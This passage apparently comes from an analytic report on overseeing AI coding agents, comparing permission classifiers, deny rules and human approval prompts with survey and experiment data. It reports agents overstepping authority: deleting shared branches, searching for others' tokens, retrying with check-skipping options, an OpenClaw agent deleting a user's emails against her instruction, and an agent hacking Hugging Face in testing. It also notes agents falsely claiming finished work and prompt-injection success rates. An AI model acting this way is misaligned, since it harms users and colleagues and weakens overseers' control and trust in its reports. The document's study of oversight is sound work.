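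*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times.

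In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. Auto mode caught about 83% of Anthropic's real ones. The two companies used different cases, so these rates don't show which tool is better.

One test compared the tools directly, but only on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over the agent. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. Even without auto mode, attacks on Claude's newest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had few left to block. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, which provides much less evidence than 720 different attacks would.

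In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an administrator sets each tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny, instead of having a model judge individual actions. A project can tighten its group's rules but not loosen them, which avoids the problem of soft denies that each engineer can override. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

By default, GitLab allows reading and asks before writing or deleting. It hides denied tools from the agent. These rules are more predictable than a classifier but coarser, since a rule for a tool can't distinguish harmless uses from harmful ones. They apply to GitLab's chat and editor extensions, not to agents that run in its automated build system.

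### Written instructions and enforced rules

Engineers can also restrict an agent with written instructions. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md, where a team keeps standing instructions such as "never commit secrets". The agent interprets these instructions and usually tries to follow them, but the harness doesn't stop it from breaking them. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes such advice from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which apply whatever the agent decides. Soldani considers confusing advice with enforcement the most common way people lose control of an agent.

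*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often a written security rule has an enforceable equivalent. A language model identified 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files collected in August 2026 and compared them with Claude Code's documented controls. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. By the strictest standard, 4.4% of the rules had a built-in control that covered them completely (95% confidence interval 2.6–6.7%). Under looser standards, the share rose to about 16%.

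A deny rule can enforce "do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. It can't enforce "never commit secrets or tokens," because permission rules match commands and file paths, not file contents. Instructions with conditions are also hard to enforce. A rule can block a publishing command or require approval every time, but it can't detect whether the team is making a release.

The strict standard makes the gap look wider than it would be for a team that accepted blunter rules. Requiring approval for every publishing command would cover the release rule, though it would cause some unnecessary prompts. Teams may also use safeguards that Yan didn't measure, such as a program that scans each change for passwords. A separate check suggested that the method found only about two-thirds of the security rules in a file. The sample came from a search that ranked files by relevance, and 58%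 of the projects had no stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), so the percentages may not apply to large, established projects.

Yan's more general criticism is that the file gives no feedback. An engineer can write two "never" rules on adjacent lines without learning that she can enforce only the first. Yan suggests that the tool show beside each rule whether a control supports it. The work this requires seems small compared with the harm from a rule that everyone mistakenly believes is enforced.

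In auto mode, instructions in CLAUDE.md have somewhat more force, because the classifier also reads that file and can block an action that would violate them. But this still depends on how a model interprets the instructions. Restrictions the engineer states in the chat can also disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must always apply.

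In the database example, the team can enforce "never delete production data" by withholding the production password from the agent. It can't use permissions to enforce "never drop a column that another program still reads", because permission rules can't detect which columns the billing program reads. The team would have to write a check that searches every project for uses of the column, or have someone who knows the billing program approve the migration.

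## When the agent should stop and ask

When no rule or automatic check covers a problem, such as the billing program's need for `fax_number`, the engineer depends on the agent to notice it and stop. The agent can ask her a question, offer her a choice, or leave a step undone and explain why. When it hands her a decision that its permissions allowed it to make, it lowers its own level of autonomy.

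### Four grounds for stopping

An agent can have four different reasons to stop, and one step may involve several of them.

| Ground | In the database example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is ambiguous | "Remove the column" could mean preparing the change or also applying it to production | The engineer's account of what she meant |
| Nobody has authorised the action | The agent wants to turn off a protection on staging | Permission from someone entitled to give it |
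| Nobody can undo the action | Dropping the production column destroys the numbers | A last confirmation, or a reversible substitute such as renaming the column |
| The agent doubts its own result | It searched one project and concluded that nothing reads the column | More checking, or knowledge that another team has |

The engineer can answer some of these questions better than others. She knows what she meant, so she can usually clarify an ambiguous instruction. She may not have the authority to approve the staging change, because the whole team uses staging. She also wrongly believes that no program reads the column, so if the agent asks her whether the migration is safe, she will probably repeat that mistake. Her chance of catching a problem (*q* in the asking rule) therefore depends on why the agent is asking.

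Whether asking helps also depends on how the agent words the question. "May I run the migration?" gives the engineer no new information. The agent could instead write, "I searched only this project for `fax_number`. Does any other program use the customer database?" She would then know what the agent hasn't checked, and might remember the invoices.

An agent that doubts its own result can often do better than ask, by searching the other projects if it has access to them, or by finishing the safe part of the work and stating what remains uncertain. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). Agents often express too little uncertainty. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often encountered agents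 that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

### Overeager actions and honest mistakes

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An attacker may have hijacked it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not currently see the latter in practice. The two more ordinary reasons are overeagerness and honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example when it assumes a shared resource is a test copy.

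Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent attempted migrations on a production database, and in another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. The table gives five cases that Anthropic adapted from the log to show what its permission classifier should block.

| Situation | What the agent did | Why it should have stopped |
|---|---|---|
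| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in version control) | Listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them | The user may have meant only the branches on her own computer, and the deletion was irreversible |
| A user said "cancel my job" | Picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The job might have belonged to someone else |
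| A login error interrupted a task | Searched configuration files for other access tokens | Those tokens might have been meant for a different task |
| It wanted to share a script for debugging | Prepared a command to post the script on an outside website | The user might have considered the script confidential |
| A check failed before a deployment | Tried again with an option that skips the check | The deployment could affect shared systems |

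An agent that deletes old branches its user's colleagues still use may be overeager or may have made an honest mistake. It was mistaken if it believed that all the branches belonged to the user, and overeager if it knew that colleagues used them but judged that deleting them would still be helpful. A reminder to respect other people's work might stop the overeager agent, but not the mistaken one, which thinks it is already doing so.

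An agent can exceed its authority even when its action serves the goal. For example, it could be right that the trial run needs the staging change and that the engineer wants the trial run, but still lack permission from anyone who controls staging.

Going beyond instructions, which managers often welcome in good employees, works best when the person who benefits also bears the risk and can reverse the action. In the database example, the engineer gets a successful trial run, but her colleagues lose a protection without knowing it. A limit that applies only when the agent agrees with it is also of little use to the engineer, because she has to predict whether the agent will agree before she can rely on it.

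When an agent gives part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent, a missing authorisation can become harder to see. The first agent's instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so almost any task looks authorised to the subagent. If the first agent writes "turn off the staging protection", the subagent has little reason to ask whether the engineer wanted this. Anthropic therefore uses a classifier to check the instruction at handover, when the classifier can still detect that the first agent chose the task.

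### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. These two aims can conflict when an agent decides whether to ask.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old version of the spec with the new one, which tells the model to follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. The model should check with the user if she might not endorse her request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative when needed. It should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or carrying it out indirectly. It may predict what the user would decide, but it must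 not treat that prediction as a decision she has made.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several OpenAI examples that concern the scope of a task. In one, the model must propose specific terms before booking a business trip to London, including a maximum of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the booking. It must then stay within these terms even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In another, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

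The London example almost directly addresses the problem of overeager agents, because the limit holds even when breaking it would help. But the user and the model had agreed on that limit beforehand, and cases where nobody mentioned a limit are harder. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples on similar grounds. He says that several considerations in them all support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict.

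The new version also moves the principle on controlling and communicating side effects to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this change, though he passes on an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave clearer guidance on authorisation.

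The model is also instructed to treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This is sensible in a staging environment, where an agent's mistakes affect real colleagues. OpenAI had recently dealt with a much more serious case, in which one of its agents hacked the company Hugging Face during testing.

These provisions describe OpenAI's goals. CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that the company acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated document.

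### The staging change under two approaches

Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic sets a more specific standard for authorisation in its instructions to the permission classifier. These are useful to compare with the Spec because both can be applied to the same step.

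Suppose the agent's trial run has just failed because of the protection on staging. Under the Model Spec, the agent has to interpret its task. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Turning off a protection for the whole team is better read as a side effect the engineer hasn't accepted than as a missing detail, so the agent should ask or look for an alternative, such as a private copy of staging. But it will reach that conclusion only if it realises who else uses the setting.

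By contrast, Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It can therefore block the staging change regardless of the trial run's benefit. However, it may also block some changes the engineer would have welcomed, such as turning off a setting that only she uses.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because the Spec guides the model doing the work, while the classifier checks a model from outside. A model that treated everything it chose as unauthorised would have to ask permission for almost every function it wrote. For the agent's own conduct, the Spec's approach is more practical for edits to the engineer's working copy, and Anthropic's presumption is safer for anything other people use.

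Neither approach fully settles who may give the permission. OpenAI's chain of command ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users. The engineer's colleagues are not in this ranking, although under the Spec, the model should also take care of people its work affects. If the engineer tells the agent it may change anything on staging, her instruction overrides a default about side effects, but it doesn't mean her team has agreed.

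### When a question is worth the interruption

An engineer who has to answer too many questions may prefer to do the work herself. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38% of developers said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting one would take more effort than doing the task. But 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

Developers seemed to want check-ins about problems they had already encountered. Of those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to check in about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of other respondents. Those who had intervened over unrequested changes more often wanted a check-in when the agent departed from its plan (59% against 34%). The gap was widest for excessive time or spending (63% against 20%). These are associations between survey answers, so they don't show how many questions these developers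 would tolerate from a real agent.

In an invented example, an agent is removing `fax_number` from an export function and doesn't know whether to delete the field or leave it blank, because a partner company's program may expect a fixed number of fields. It estimates an 80% chance that deletion is right. A wrong guess would take 40 minutes to repair, so guessing would lead to 8 minutes of repair work on average. The engineer could answer a question in 3 minutes, so the agent should ask. The agent is also unsure what to call the migration script. Renaming the file takes a minute, so even if the agent guesses wrong half the time, fixing the name would take only 30 seconds on average, and it should choose a name and carry on.

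The agent can also make its questions less disruptive. If it notices the problem with the export function while reading the code, it can ask about it along with its other questions before it starts. It can also proceed on an assumption and state it clearly. Infobae reports that OpenAI recommends this for a user who is comparing job offers. The model may use a preference she mentioned earlier, such as regular hours, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. This approach is good for the export function, since the engineer can change the code during review, but bad for dropping the production column.

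OpenAI's examples also cover needless questions. In one, a user has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later orders a chocolate dessert, the model should ask once and then place the order if he confirms. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask at all, because his instruction was meant to prevent impulse purchases for himself. Similarly, an engineer who has told an agent to ask before deleting data probably doesn't want a question about each temporary file the agent created.

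### The case for leaving the decision to the agent

The agent often has more information about a step than anyone else when a decision arises. Suppose a trial run fails after the engineer has approved the plan. The agent has just read the error message and the setting that caused the failure, while the people who wrote the permission rules have never seen her project. If the agent also found a code comment that mentions invoices, it could ask about billing, which no general rule would have required.

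An agent can also decide case by case whether to ask. A fixed rule that requires approval for every change to staging covers both correcting a spelling mistake and removing a safeguard. An agent with good judgement would ask only about the safeguard, so the engineer would get fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one.

The argument also depends on the agent being able to estimate its own uncertainty. If it is confident about an edit but unsure about a migration, it could use that difference to decide when to ask, and nobody would have to list the dangerous cases in advance.

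### When the agent is wrong and confident

The weakness of this argument is that an agent that misjudges its authority may have no doubts about it. In an honest mistake, the agent thinks the staging setting affects only its own trial run, so it changes the setting and sees no reason to ask. An overeager agent may understand whose setting it is but consider the change so clearly helpful that it sees nothing to ask about. Uncertainty is a useful signal for the export function, where the agent knows that it doesn't know, but a much poorer signal of a missing authorisation.

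Much depends on which actions the agent is unsure about. In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 200 of which exceed its authority, and asks 500 questions.

| How likely the agent is to ask when it is about to exceed its authority | Questions about permitted actions | Questions about unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions with no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as likely as otherwise | 415 | 85 | 115 |
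| Equally likely | 490 | 10 | 190 |
| Half as likely | 495 | 5 | 195 |

All three agents interrupt the engineer equally often, and she might consider any of them careful. Only the first does much to prevent unauthorised actions, and even that one takes more than half of them without asking. To find out which kind of agent it has, a team would have to give the agent test tasks with known limits and check whether it asks at those limits, rather than just count its questions.

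The classifier's mistakes about consent are indirect evidence that this judgement is difficult for models. In one example, it treated a single earlier approval as permission for a similar action later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An agent has to make the same judgement while trying to finish the task. However, it has more information than the classifier, which sees no tool results, so it may make these errors at a different rate.

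*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University. Across thousands of test runs, agents exceeded the authority users had granted in 19.2% of cases. The rate in ordinary work could be quite different, because a test can include many more opportunities to exceed a limit than an engineer's normal day.

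The post also describes a case where the user had stated the limit explicitly. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software seems to have dropped the instruction when it condensed the conversation to fit the model's context window. The agent began deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

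When Yue asked afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. That doesn't fit well with the theory that the instruction had disappeared, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what happened at the time. Either way, the agent did not ask, although the instruction was clear and specifically covered deletion. Its weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox had also been a poor guide to how it would behave on the real one.

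OpenAI appears to have had a related problem before a release. In September 2026 Reuters, relaying a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, said that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became available to developers in mid-November, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's announcements. These describe better results on demanding tasks and more economical output but don't mention scope, so the release doesn't show whether OpenAI solved the problem or how often the new model stops to ask when it reaches a limit.

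### Triggers that don't depend on the agent's doubts

A harness can instead trigger a question without relying on the agent's judgement. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes basing the trigger on the type of task. The method sorts requests into 30 types, using data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. It calculates how often people declared a tie for each type, and treats a high rate as a sign of ambiguity or disagreement. When the rate exceeds a chosen threshold, the system takes precautions, such as asking one clarifying question or having a second model check the work.

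In Gu's tests, knowing the task type improved predictions of which model people would prefer and how difficult they would find a prompt. This supports sorting requests by type, but Gu didn't test the questions with users. A tie can also mean that both answers were good, in which case a question would waste the user's time. The data come from single exchanges in which neither model could change anything. The database job would probably count as one task type throughout, so the method would treat the harmless form edit and the staging change alike.

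Facts about the individual action seem a better basis for deciding when the agent should stop and ask for authorisation. A harness can look up whether a setting belongs to the engineer or the whole team, whether a tested backup exists, and whether the engineer's request named the system the agent is about to change. None of these facts depends on how confident the agent is. A lookup would catch the honest mistake about staging, because the team's records would list the setting as shared even though the agent believed it was private. The lookup would be only as reliable as those records, and many teams don't keep a complete list of who uses what.

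The agent's doubts are still useful for ambiguous instructions and for facts nobody thought to record, such as the comment about invoices. The agent can be allowed to ask questions beyond those the harness's rules require, but not to skip a required question because it feels confident. It would then have to ask about the staging setting even if it felt sure, and could ask about the export function if it felt unsure, although no rule required it to.

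## How engineers delegate and how well they check

A required question about the staging setting protects the engineer's colleagues only if she thinks before answering. Researchers can't easily find out whether engineers do. Company logs show what people clicked but not what they noticed, and surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Experimenters can plant a dangerous command and count who catches it, but the participants know they are in a study.

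### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the default settings still required a person to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. More experienced users interrupted it in around 9% of turns.

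Anthropic takes this as a sign that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each step beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users still exercise control, but at a different point.

The figures clearly show that people give up step-by-step approval, but they are weaker evidence that people monitor the agent instead. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). If new and experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, experienced users stop Claude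 to correct or inform it in about 3% of turns, compared with just under 2% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

Some of the increase in interruptions could happen without users paying more attention. New users can refuse a command at the prompt, but those who have turned prompts off can object only by interrupting. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The analysis covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day.

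Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct, so the drop doesn't prove they became careless.

Most turns are short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest are not. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then declined somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. That may be true, but the length of a turn doesn't measure how well the agent used the time.

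Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers.

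All these data come from one company, and Claude did most of the classifying. Software is also easier to test and review than most work, so people in other fields may move away from approval more slowly. Customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models show a similar pattern, though. A person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

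In its August 2026 announcement of auto mode as Claude Code's default, Anthropic reported that almost half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, lets the agent do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with almost all permission checks turned off.

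### Differences between developers

Wu and colleagues, led from North Carolina State University, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Developers gave high autonomy (4 or 5) most often for testing (53%) and least often for planning (34%). But the answers for every activity covered the whole scale. For example, 12% of developers supervised agents closely in testing, and 13% let them work independently in planning.

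Average differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings (95% confidence interval 22.7–32.7%), while average differences between activities explained only 2.1% (0.4–4.8%). Knowing who is using an agent would therefore help far more in guessing how much freedom it has than knowing what kind of work it is doing. Adaptive autonomy, by contrast, is supposed to follow the task and its risks. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes, and that many tools encourage this by setting permissions for a whole session or project.

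The model left 70.3% of the variation unexplained. That includes measurement error and any differences in how individual developers treat different activities. One developer may supervise tests closely because they run on shared systems, while another supervises documentation closely because customers rely on it. Both would be adapting to risk, but their choices would partly cancel out in the averages. The activities are also broad, since "testing" could mean running checks on a private copy or turning off a protection on staging. Some of the difference between developers may only reflect how they use a five-point scale.

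About half the developers in Wu and colleagues' sample said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

The survey asked about seven types of action. The share of developers who often approved one without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools. Given the 61% figure, a team can't assume that an engineer who reads every line of code will also notice what a command does to staging. The figure doesn't mean that most careful reviewers are reckless, though, because it would include a developer who examines six types closely but often lets the agent fetch web pages without close review.

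Of the surveyed developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The reason is unclear. Some developers may have learned about incidents from their own mistakes, or the knowledge may have made them judge their own habits more harshly. Both explanations are more plausible than learning about incidents making people careless.

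That second possibility is a problem for the whole comparison. Respondents decide for themselves what "close review" means, and a conscientious engineer may call a check superficial that a colleague would call thorough. Self-reports can't settle this, and correlations in a survey taken at one time can't show causation. The respondents also don't represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited them through social media, referrals and a paid panel, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones.

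The survey also partly tested whether people who approve fewer actions supervise in other ways. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards, such as restricted access or extra review, and none of the 110 comparisons was significant. These developers also tended to examine actions less closely when the agent asked for approval. They may have watched its output more attentively instead, but the survey didn't test that.

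### Catching a planted command

To measure attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what the testers were told was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

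The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's permission classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The table, calculated from Anthropic's totals, shows how much their decisions overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5% (right-hand column). Using their judgement as a backup to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a second check of the same command adds little.

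Detection also fell during a session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue and habit are the obvious explanation, and research on security warnings has long found that repeated exposure reduces attention. But people who approve quickly also get through more prompts, so careless testers may make up a larger share of those still being tested late in a session. Placing the dangerous prompt at random would reduce this concern, but Anthropic doesn't say how the experimenters chose its position.

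The setting probably made people less careful than they would be at work. The testers had no customers, colleagues or code of their own to protect, and they could reasonably assume that little in a test environment mattered. An engineer who sees the name of her own production database has more reason to stop. But the danger of the experiment's commands was clear from their text, and the migration in the database example would give the engineer no such warning. Every tester also met a dangerous command within one session, whereas an engineer may go months without one and come to expect that every prompt is safe.

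Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. It chose what to compare and announced that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure. The comparison is also incomplete because Anthropic gave no false-alarm rates for this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's earlier test, though, auto mode wrongly blocked very few ordinary actions.

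The 13.6% detection rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a particular engineer would catch a particular mistake. Still, engineers at work would have to catch mistakes several times as often before a permission prompt became a reliable safeguard, and detection was easier in the experiment because the danger was obvious and came after a short wait. An independent group could settle much of this by repeating the experiment with engineers working on their own projects.

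### Refusing prompts and refusing plans

Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many people click through the prompts by reflex and look at plans more carefully. This may well be right, but the rates don't prove it.

A careful engineer would refuse few requests if most were harmless. Suppose 20 of 10,000 prompts are for harmful commands. An engineer who refused only those 20 would have a refusal rate of 0.2%, far below the actual 3%. Another might reach 3% by refusing 300 prompts because she dislikes how the agent is working, yet approve 17 of the 20 harmful commands. To tell which engineer checks more carefully, someone has to know which requests were harmful, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

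Rejecting a plan also differs from rejecting a single command. An engineer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design or forgot to mention a requirement. Anthropic's analysis of who decides what supports this explanation, since people made most of the planning decisions but few of the execution decisions. Engineers have opinions about what the agent should do and can express them when they review a plan. When they respond to a prompt, they are judging one command in a sequence they have mostly left to the agent.

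For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. The practitioners considered an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where it was running. How closely they checked also depended on trust and time pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since the person may only be tired. If a harness stopped requiring approval for staging commands after an engineer approved 50 in a row, it could be responding to her fatigue.

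They also recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. When the engineer refuses a command that turns off the protection on staging, she may object only to that command or to any change in shared settings. If the agent assumes she objects only to the command, it may look for another way to turn off the protection.

### The asking rule with a measured rate

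Under the asking rule, a question is worthwhile when *pqL*, the average loss it prevents, is greater than *c*, the cost of asking. In the earlier examples, the engineer catches half of all harmful actions and each question costs $5. The table keeps the other assumptions but replaces the one-half catch rate with the rates from Anthropic's experiment.

| Chance of catching a harmful action (*q*) | Staging change | Production column |
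|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (assumed earlier) | $10.00 | $500 |
| 0.17 (early in a session) | $3.40 | $170 |
| 0.136 (average of all testers) | $2.72 | $136 |
| 0.05 (after 50 or more prompts) | $1.00 | $50 |

At the average rate, a prompt about the staging change prevents a loss of $2.72 but costs $5. It would be worthwhile only if the engineer caught at least one in four harmful changes. A prompt about a production change is still worthwhile even late in a session.

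The team would do better to prohibit the agent from changing staging, or to give it a private copy, because the expected loss is $20 without a prompt and still more than $17 with one. A prompt is also inadequate for the production column, where it only reduces the expected loss from $1,000 to $864. This is a strong argument for renaming the column first.

The $5 cost applies only if the engineer takes the time to read the request. Approving it within two seconds costs much less, so in theory even a poor prompt might save more than it costs. But quick approval is probably also why so few problems are detected. If she slows down enough to catch more of them, each question will cost more.

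The rule also treats each question separately, which the experiment suggests is wrong. If 50 harmless prompts do reduce detection from 17% to 5%, they reduce the value of a later prompt about the production column from $170 to $50. Each harmless prompt then costs an average of $2.40 in lost protection, in addition to taking the engineer's time. That figure depends on invented losses and on fatigue being the cause of the decline, but the potential loss of protection is a reason to remove needless prompts even if a team doesn't mind the interruptions.

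### What earlier automation research predicted

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. As Wu and colleagues summarise her argument, what remains can be the hardest part of the work, because people have to monitor a system they no longer operate and take over when something unusual happens, using skills that fade without practice. If designers automate a decision because a machine makes it faster or better than a person, they are then asking that person to judge decisions she couldn't have made as quickly or as well herself.

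Bainbridge also argues that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain. In the asking rule, a better agent lowers *p* but may also lower *q*.

A more reliable agent can still reduce losses overall, even if the engineer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a new model reduces the chance of a harmful migration from 0.02 to 0.002, and the engineer gets so used to good results that her detection rate drops from 13.6% to 5%. The expected loss from harmful migrations she misses still falls from $864 to $95. It would be a mistake to credit her supervision for this improvement and then give the agent a more dangerous task, expecting her to catch its errors.

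A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues ranked systems by their "degree of automation". With more automation, people and machines together did better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall, though less consistently. But when more automated systems failed, performance was worse and people understood the situation less well. These problems were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

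Coding agents are well past that point, since they choose most of the commands they run. The experiments mainly had people monitor or control a process and respond when the automation failed. A code reviewer has an advantage over those participants because she can take a day to study a change and ask its author about it. An engineer at a permission prompt has less of an advantage because, although she can wait before answering, she has often been doing something else and must work out what the agent has done.

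In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. Half agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

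### More changes than reviewers can read

Code review gives people more time to think than a permission prompt does, but agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

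The company came close to its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
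| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People were still reviewing more pull requests in total than before. If these shares had the same starting point as the growth in volume, then for every 100 pull requests at the beginning, there were later 310. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one quadrupled from 61 to about 245.

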